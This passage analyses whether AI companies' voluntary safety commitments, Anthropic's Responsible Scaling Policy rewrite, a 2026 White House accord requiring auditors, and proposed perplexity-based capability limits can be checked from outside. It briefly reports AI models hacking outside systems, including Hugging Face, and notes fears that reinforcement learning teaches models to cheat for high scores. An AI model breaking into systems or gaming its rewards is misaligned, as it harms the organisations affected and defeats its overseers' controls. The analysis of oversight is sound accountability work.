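The clearest difference between the stronger and weaker arrangements is whether outsiders can visit. Under both the Vienna Document and the FATF, foreign visitors compare what a government reports with what they find. Declarations without such visits can reveal a careless omission, as in Japan, but would not expose a well-prepared false report.

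Quotas and fixed turns made that access easier to accept. The Soviet military knew it would face at most three inspections a year, and finance ministers know that every other country will also be reviewed. Neither process required a group of governments to agree first that there was something to investigate. The quotas also limited how much inspectors could check, since three inspections a year can cover only a small part of a country as large as Russia.

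Publication mattered less than one might expect. The plutonium figures were public, yet China stopped sending them and suffered no visible loss. The Vienna inspectors' reports went only to governments, but governments were the ones who could act on them. The FATF's published lists have force because banks read them, and banks have money at stake and a legal duty to be careful.

The Vienna Document attached no consequences to a bad result when Russia prepared to invade. The FATF could impose consequences on most countries, but it often measured the wrong thing. A government under pressure will improve whatever the inspectors grade, and passing a law is easier than building a police force that enforces it. The same could happen if auditors graded AI companies mainly on their written policies. The tuna programme in the eastern Pacific avoided both problems by measuring the harm itself and penalising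 each boat that reached its limit.

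## Have frontier AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Most leading AI companies have kept the promises that anyone can check, such as publishing a safety framework, but outsiders usually can't tell whether the companies follow those frameworks. Anthropic made the most demanding promise, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. That promise was never tested, because the company withdrew it in February 2026.

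### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, which is called red-teaming
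2. share information about risks with governments and with one another
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help users to recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests
7. do research on the risks AI poses to society
8. use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people to understand it

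The text named the parties, but little else in it would pass the five-part test. The commitments had no deadlines, and nobody was responsible for checking them. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. Some of the wording was very broad, such as a promise to commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could keep releasing models outside the pledge. The September version fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

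### Thirty yes-or-no questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. Many of these came from the commitments' vague wording.

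The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but that can't be right. With eleven zeros and no company meeting more than two of the three indicators, the average could not exceed 21 per cent.)

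A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to explain how. A company could have guarded its weights carefully and published nothing about it, partly because describing the defences would help a thief.

A score of zero is stronger evidence that a company broke a commitment if the company couldn't have kept it in secret. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to reward people for reporting flaws, and such a reward works only if people know about it. Wang and colleagues found these scores especially surprising because companies have every reason to advertise the rewards.

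High scores also need careful interpretation. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, but half of the companies received full marks because they made no models that produce either. Without that commitment, the overall average would fall to about 47 per cent. The scorers also gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

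The study can't show what the pledge caused because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for similar companies that did not sign. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge suited the first group's existing business better. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps it sell them. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after any future pledge, partly to clarify what they changed because of it.

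These scores are now out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the exercise. The nearest recent equivalent is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Anthropic again received the highest grade and led in five of six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed, with Mistral last. The index grades safety practices in general, so a rise or fall since 2024 would not show whether a company had become better at keeping its promises to the White House.

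### Two clauses from Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included most of the leading American developers, along with Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral, the Chinese company Zhipu, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them.

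The companies also promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The table applies the five-part test to both promises.

| Part of the test | Publish a safety framework | Hold back a model if safeguards can't keep its risks below the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Named party | Each signatory | Each signatory |
| Defined act or limit | Mostly: publication is clear, but companies can disagree about what counts as a framework | Weak: each company sets its own thresholds and judges the remaining risk |
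| Date | The Paris summit, February 2025 | None |
| Specified evidence | The published framework | None; companies may keep sensitive details from the public |
| Checker with access | Anyone who can read it | None; companies need only explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" |

The promise to publish is easy to keep and to check, but a company that keeps its promise to hold back a model could lose its place in the market, and outsiders have almost no way to check whether it has done so. Companies can also easily revise that promise, because the signatories wrote that their approaches under all eight paragraphs of the Seoul commitments "may evolve", provided that they explain the changes publicly. A company could therefore weaken its promise to hold back dangerous models, publish its reasons and argue that it was still honouring the commitments.

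### Who published a framework?

The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that four more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, a few days before the deadline: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The table sorts all twenty signatories using *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker run by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

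| Status in late 2025 | Original sixteen | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Companies published most of the twelve frameworks by the Seoul deadline or soon after. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit, and METR (2025) analysed nine more in March 2025. The deadline probably prompted several of these nine, since many appeared in the weeks before it. xAI published only a draft in February, covering future models it had not begun to develop. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

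Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still counted twelve companies with frameworks in early 2026, a year after the deadline. By then California and the European Union had passed laws that require them from some developers, so any frameworks published later would be weaker evidence that companies were keeping their voluntary promise.

The companies without a framework chose to sign the commitments, and the text makes no exception to the deadline for a signatory that has fallen behind its competitors. They may still have an excuse, because the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed.

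IBM summarised its existing rules for managing AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists these documents separately because it doesn't consider them frameworks for severe risks. An outsider who accepted them would count twelve of the original sixteen companies as having kept the promise, instead of ten.

Publishing a framework also proves little about its quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve and found a median score of about 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of its competitors would score 54 per cent. Many commitments were so vague that the assessors could not tell how to check whether a company had kept them.

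### Following a framework

It is harder to find out whether a company follows its own framework, because most of the evidence is inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) tried to assess whether companies followed their frameworks separately from whether they had published them. It rated some frameworks as "substantially implemented", but relied on the companies' own survey answers. For others, it listed the extent of implementation as unclear.

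The most detailed admission of failure came from Anthropic's review of its own compliance. In October 2024 the company reported that it had fallen short of its Responsible Scaling Policy in a few ways during the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

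Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems reasonable for a three-day delay. It could identify the delay because its rule was precise. A company that had promised only "regular" testing would have had no lapse to report. But outsiders learned of the lapses only because Anthropic chose to publish them. Anthropic responded in part by extending the interval between tests to six months.

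Outsiders can more easily tell whether a company has kept a commitment when it owes them something directly. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. The institute could tell because it was supposed to receive the access itself.

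Customers can also notice when a safety report is missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published a safety report only some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google said it was honouring them. Under the Seoul text, companies promise public transparency but have no deadline for reporting on each model, so both sides could defend their reading.

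### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. In it, the company promised to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a given level of ability. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons would require a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out what the company would do if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would "pause training" until that security was in place.

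Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. The company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

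| | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| When must Anthropic hold back? | When it can't meet the required safeguards, unless it invokes the exception for reckless competitors | When it has a clear lead, or when every close competitor can make a strong case that it has contained the risk |
| Security against hackers backed by major states | Required at the highest level of ability in AI research | Recommended to the industry |
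| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when it releases a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models in internal use, plus a "Roadmap" of safety goals |
| Outside review | A yearly check on whether it followed its procedures | The same check, plus a review of the risk report in narrow circumstances |

The new conditions under which Anthropic must hold back don't cover the most likely case, in which several companies are similarly advanced and one of them is careless. Anthropic would then have no obligation to wait, because it would not have a clear lead and its competitors would not all be safe. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies.

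In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the latest version found, adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that the conditions don't cover. That describes an intention, and an outsider could not show that the company had failed to give a pause strong consideration.

### The case for dropping it

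Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had become more interested in competition than in safety. Third, no single company could provide the strongest safeguards. A study by the research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

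The underlying argument was that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its influence and its ability to do leading safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

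Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without a pause, perhaps lasting years, or something close to one. He argued that this prospect distorted the company's assessment of risk, because staff who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold would have been calling for the business to halt.

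This is a serious problem with any promise when the party that makes it also does the measuring. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, a capability that would have crossed a threshold. The company admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic then replaced that threshold with a higher one in the rewrite. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it was not hiding the issue.

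Karnofsky also gives some of the best evidence that the old policy changed the company's behaviour. He credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, work that required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He has a stake in the matter, but he volunteers that he isn't sure the result was worth the effort and that the policy may have drawn attention away from more ordinary security work. If he is right, the policy had an effect even though no outsider could fully check compliance, because staff used it to settle internal arguments.

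### The case against Anthropic

The critics mostly accept that the old promise was unworkable, but they object that people relied on it. Zvi Mowshowitz collects examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In one, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who missed them could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still face consequences for breaking its word.

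Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed for revision and had contained some form of exception since 2023. But Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. That concession largely settles the question of trust in the critics' favour, because Anthropic gained goodwill, and probably recruits, from a promise that sounded firmer than it was.

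Under the five-part test, it is harder to say that the company broke its promise. It changed the terms openly before the condition for a pause had been met, and published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. The European Union did something similar in 1995 when it openly objected to its halibut quota, as the rules allowed, instead of secretly exceeding it.

Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, first viewed the rewrite negatively but became cautiously positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not have kept. They note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, but they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in return. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements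 if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The new policy is easier to check in some respects. Anyone can see whether a risk report appears within six months of the last one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of its Roadmap goals, one of which was to launch some ambitious security research projects. But the company chooses those goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports.

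Anthropic must get outside experts to review a risk report only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and Anthropic's own leaders or trustees judge that the public version omits something important. Anthropic has also revised its definition of such a model twice since February. Under the July wording, a model would not count if overall AI progress was holding steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. The company says it is trying to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this is hard to define, which may well be true. But a changing definition makes it difficult for outsiders to check whether a review is required. The better safeguard may be an April 2026 change that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, request an outside review whether or not a model meets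 the definition.

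## How checkable are the AI safety promises made in late 2026?

In September 2026 six American companies promised the White House that outside auditors would examine their safety controls, and on 3 December they agreed to hire those auditors by the end of the month. Outsiders should be able to find out whether each company has hired an auditor. They may never learn what the auditor examined or found, because the companies did not promise to publish the results. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a numerical limit on how capable AI may become. Such a limit could be easier to check, but it is not yet a promise, and Anthropic disputes the suggested measure.

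### Four layers of controls

President Trump and executives of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Trump published the text on Truth Social, and the American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has archived a copy. The accord has one page of commitments, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and one page of signatures.

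The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Many reports list xAI instead of SpaceX, but *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company is now part of SpaceX. The White House used the name SpaceX in December. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed both the 2023 and the Seoul pledges, did not sign this one.

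Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the main clauses, which describe four layers:

1. *Internal controls.* Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
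2. *An internal team.* It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An external auditor or evaluator.* It independently assesses the same controls.
4. *An independent committee of the board.* It receives reports from the staff and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Large companies have a similar system for their accounts. Staff run financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of the board oversees the process. But investors can read the accounts and the outside auditor's opinion, whereas under the accord the auditors report only to the company's own board.

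A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The promises also appear to require fairly little change. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that the top developers had the kind of internal controls described in the first layer. The promises of an external auditor and a board committee may require more change, though probably not at every company.

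Most of the accord concerns procedures, but the clause on hacking concerns a result that outsiders can sometimes observe, because an organisation may notice when a model breaks into its computers. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that three signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another break-in would be good evidence that a company's controls had failed, but the company could still say it had kept its promise, because it had promised to have controls and had them. If the victim noticed nothing, outsiders would depend on the company to report the incident, whereas in the eastern Pacific tuna fishery someone other than the captain counted the dead dolphins.

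### Five commitments with dates

The September text set no dates. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter in mid-October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

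On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. The table applies the five-part test to each.

| Commitment | Named party | Defined act or limit | Date | Specified evidence | Checker with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Each of the six | Weak: no minimum size or powers | 31 December 2026 | None | None |
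| Hire an external auditor | Each of the six | Partly: hiring is clear, but not who qualifies or what they examine | 31 December 2026 | None, though a contract would prove it | None; anyone could ask a named auditor |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Each of the six | Mostly: the announcement is clear, its contents are not | 31 December 2026 | The announcement itself | Anyone who can read it |
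| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Each of the six | Weak: no stated minimum | 31 January 2027 | None | None |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Each of the six | A meeting is clear, but it is only an aim | 31 January 2027 | None | The committee, which belongs to the company |

The roadmap will be the easiest to check, since anyone can look for it on 1 January. But as with the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, a company could meet the deadline with a vague roadmap with distant dates.

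The companies could form an internal team just by renaming one they already have. The accord also says that they should "empower" the team, which is much harder to judge from outside. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The people at OpenAI who could see the danger did not have the power to make executives act on it.

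The minimum standards could be serious or trivial. Under the accord, the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If they set a common minimum by consensus, the least willing company will have the most influence over it, as in Underdal's law of the least ambitious program. If each company sets its own minimum, outsiders will have no common standard to judge the companies by.

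According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House statement says each company "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January. A company whose committee met in March would therefore not have broken its promise if it had tried to meet the January deadline.

The task force is the most likely outside checker. It can ask the companies in January what they have done, and executives may not want to disappoint an administration that regulates them and buys from them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement". But the task force would have to publish what it learned before anyone else could use it. The trade commission can also sue companies for deceiving consumers, so a company that falsely announced an audit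 would risk a lawsuit.

### What would count as an audit?

Two companies could arrange very different reviews and both will have kept their promise on 31 December. Suppose Company A hires a firm on 30 December to read its written policy on cyberattacks. The firm helped write that policy, has no deadline and will report only to the board. Company B hires a specialist that does no other work for it, provides its models, its monitoring records and permission to interview staff, and promises to publish the conclusions by June.

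Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, described this gap a month before the companies agreed on dates. The accord calls for independent assessments but does not define who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A firm that helped design the controls should not judge them. A narrow audit can also mislead customers, who may take a favourable report on one safeguard as an endorsement of the whole system.

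Desai recommends that assessors disclose their business ties before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to outside review. She also recommends that their reports list what they left out. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain if companies had to buy assessments from accredited firms. Desai's description of the gap is still correct, and anyone can confirm it by reading the accord.

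Even a qualified auditor has the same conflict of interest as the private assessors under Singapore's haze law if the company chooses and pays it. Financial auditors have this conflict too. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms. The accord has no equivalent rules for AI auditors.

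Some standards for AI audits already exist. The startup AIUC published one in 2025, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives at large firms. Desai reports that AIUC has since joined with the American accountants' association to offer a combined assessment, which retests AI agents every quarter. A signatory could voluntarily adopt such a standard and say so, and outsiders would then at least know what its auditor had looked for.

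Two of the companies had already offered better access than the accord requires. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The evaluators will know whether they have received this access, just as Britain's AI Safety Institute knew that it had not received the models it expected. But a strict confidentiality agreement might prevent them from telling anyone what they find.

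The companies could close most of these gaps without a new law. Each could name its auditor, publish the contract's scope, disclose any other business it has with the auditor, set a completion date, and let the auditor publish its own summary. If a company refused to name its auditor, outsiders could not confirm that it had hired one. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted in September that the accord names no auditors.

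### Supporters, critics and their interests

Supporters see the accord as a quick and flexible way to set expectations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, Londono called it "in many ways a positive step", though he thought it left questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would do.

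The December meeting partly supports this argument. The parties went from no dates to five in about nine weeks, and no legislature had to vote. The North Sea ministers also tightened a loose pledge at a later meeting, although that took them more than two years.

Critics doubt that the companies will restrain themselves when it costs them money. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Pascal's objection applies even to checkable promises, because a company that kept its promise to hire an auditor could still release a model that the auditor thought dangerous.

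The signatories did not agree on what they had signed. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only a start and that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks thought the job was done. The text is consistent with both readings, since its only reference to legislation is that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

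Everyone involved had something to gain from reassuring the public. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and its prospectus implied a value of more than $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry and would lose business if development slowed. Trump opposed new restrictions and had tied his record to American dominance in AI. These interests explain why the companies signed such an undemanding agreement, but they could also help to enforce it. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, so executives may be careful about announcing an audit that did not happen.

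### A limit on capability

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

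Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester takes a passage that the model has not seen and records the probability that the model gives to each word before the word appears. If there are N words and the model gives them probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose the passage has four words and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave every word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Since lower perplexity means a better model, a capability limit would set a minimum perplexity that companies would agree not to go below without adequate safeguards.

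This helps a checker because it gives a number instead of a judgement like "could help with biological weapons", and anyone with full access to a model can calculate it easily. A company can also estimate the number before training begins. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and his colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers increase its data, computing power and size. If a company predicted that a planned model would cross a limit, it could prepare its safeguards first.

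The parties would have to agree on how to calculate perplexity and how to choose the test texts. Models process text as tokens, which are pieces of words, and each company splits text differently. Suppose a second model splits the same passage into eight tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Its probability for the whole passage is again 1/256, so it predicts the text as well as the first model, but its perplexity is 2 instead of 4. Testers can avoid this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. They would also need a secret, regularly renewed set of texts, because a model that has memorised a passage will predict it almost perfectly.

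A limit set at the human level of prediction would be awkward too. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than people at predicting the next token, so models that could not do most human jobs would have passed that limit years ago. The companies would have to decide how far beyond human prediction is too far, and they can't determine that from perplexity.

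### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections to the measure.

Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers first train a model to predict text, and then usually use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model far better at writing software or carrying out a long plan without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A model also becomes more capable if it has more time to reason, better tools or many copies of itself to work with, and none of these has to change its perplexity.

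The measure is also easy to game. A company could halve the probability its model gives to every word and spread the other half evenly across the model's vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. In the example above, this would raise the perplexity from 4 to about 8. The model would still rank its guesses in the same order, and the company could undo the change at any time. A checker who could examine the model's code would probably catch this, but not one who received only the results.

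Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies to stop improving perplexity and do more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. Similarly, after the Washington naval treaty capped the number of battleships, the great powers began to compete in building cruisers. More reinforcement learning could make matters worse if, as many safety researchers fear, it teaches models to get high scores by cheating.

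These objections are strong against using perplexity as the only measure, but weaker against using it alongside others, such as the total computing power used in both stages of training and a set of difficult practical tasks. A company would find it harder to game all of these at once, though a longer list would give negotiators more to argue about. Both companies have an interest in which measures are chosen, since a limit would bind whichever company reached it first.

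OpenAI and Anthropic seem to agree more on the principle of limiting the pace of AI progress than on how to measure it. Amodei's September essay had already called for limits on the rate of unchecked progress, including a possible "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model that month over safety concerns, and Altman said that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model. Outsiders can't count the models a company decided not to train, though customers can see that a rollout has stopped.

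Even a good measure would show only when a company had reached a limit. Someone would still have to decide whether the company's safeguards were adequate, and Altman and Brockman's proposal would work very differently if the company made that decision itself, rather than an outside body with the power to refuse.

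## Have government declarations and new laws made AI promises easier to check?

New laws have made AI promises easier to check, but declarations have hardly helped. Governments issued joint texts at four AI summits between 2023 and 2026, and none contains a promise that specifies an action, a date and the evidence that would show it was done. California, New York and the European Union have turned some of the companies' voluntary practices into legal duties. These laws give officials information that companies could once keep to themselves, though the public sees much less of it.

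### Four summit texts

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to identify shared risks from AI and develop policies to deal with them. The only firm date they set was for another meeting in 2024.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further in Seoul the following May. They agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit. An outsider could have checked whether proposals appeared, but the ministers did not specify who would write them or what they had to contain. The next summit produced no shared thresholds. China took part in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

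About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The United States and Britain declined, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government thought the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Vice-President JD Vance warned in his summit speech that too much regulation could kill the AI industry.

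Both countries endorsed the next declaration, in New Delhi in February 2026. The number of endorsers grew after the summit. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries, including the whole G7, and the EU. Vikaspedia, an Indian government encyclopedia, gives a total of 91.

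| Summit text | Endorsers | Clauses with an act, a date and evidence | Nearest thing to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 0 | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 0 | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | 0 | An observatory of AI's energy use |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | 0 | Voluntary projects, such as pooling research capabilities |

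The texts became vaguer about dangerous AI as more governments endorsed them, which fits Underdal's law of the least ambitious program. The hosts' priorities also mattered, since India wanted a summit about growth and access. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but his government could still endorse the declaration because it required so little.

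In New Delhi, companies separately made two voluntary promises, which Fortune (2026) calls the summit's "other tangible output". They promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models better in more languages. These promises are useful, but neither concerns severe risks.

Governments at the Bletchley summit backed an international scientific report on AI safety, and several set up institutes that test models. These steps improved monitoring, but nobody had the job of judging whether a particular government or company had kept its word.

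### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 countries tried a more structured approach in October 2023, when they published the Hiroshima code, a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It lists eleven actions, such as testing models before and after release, reporting on their limits and protecting their weights. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire that companies could use to report what they were doing on each action.

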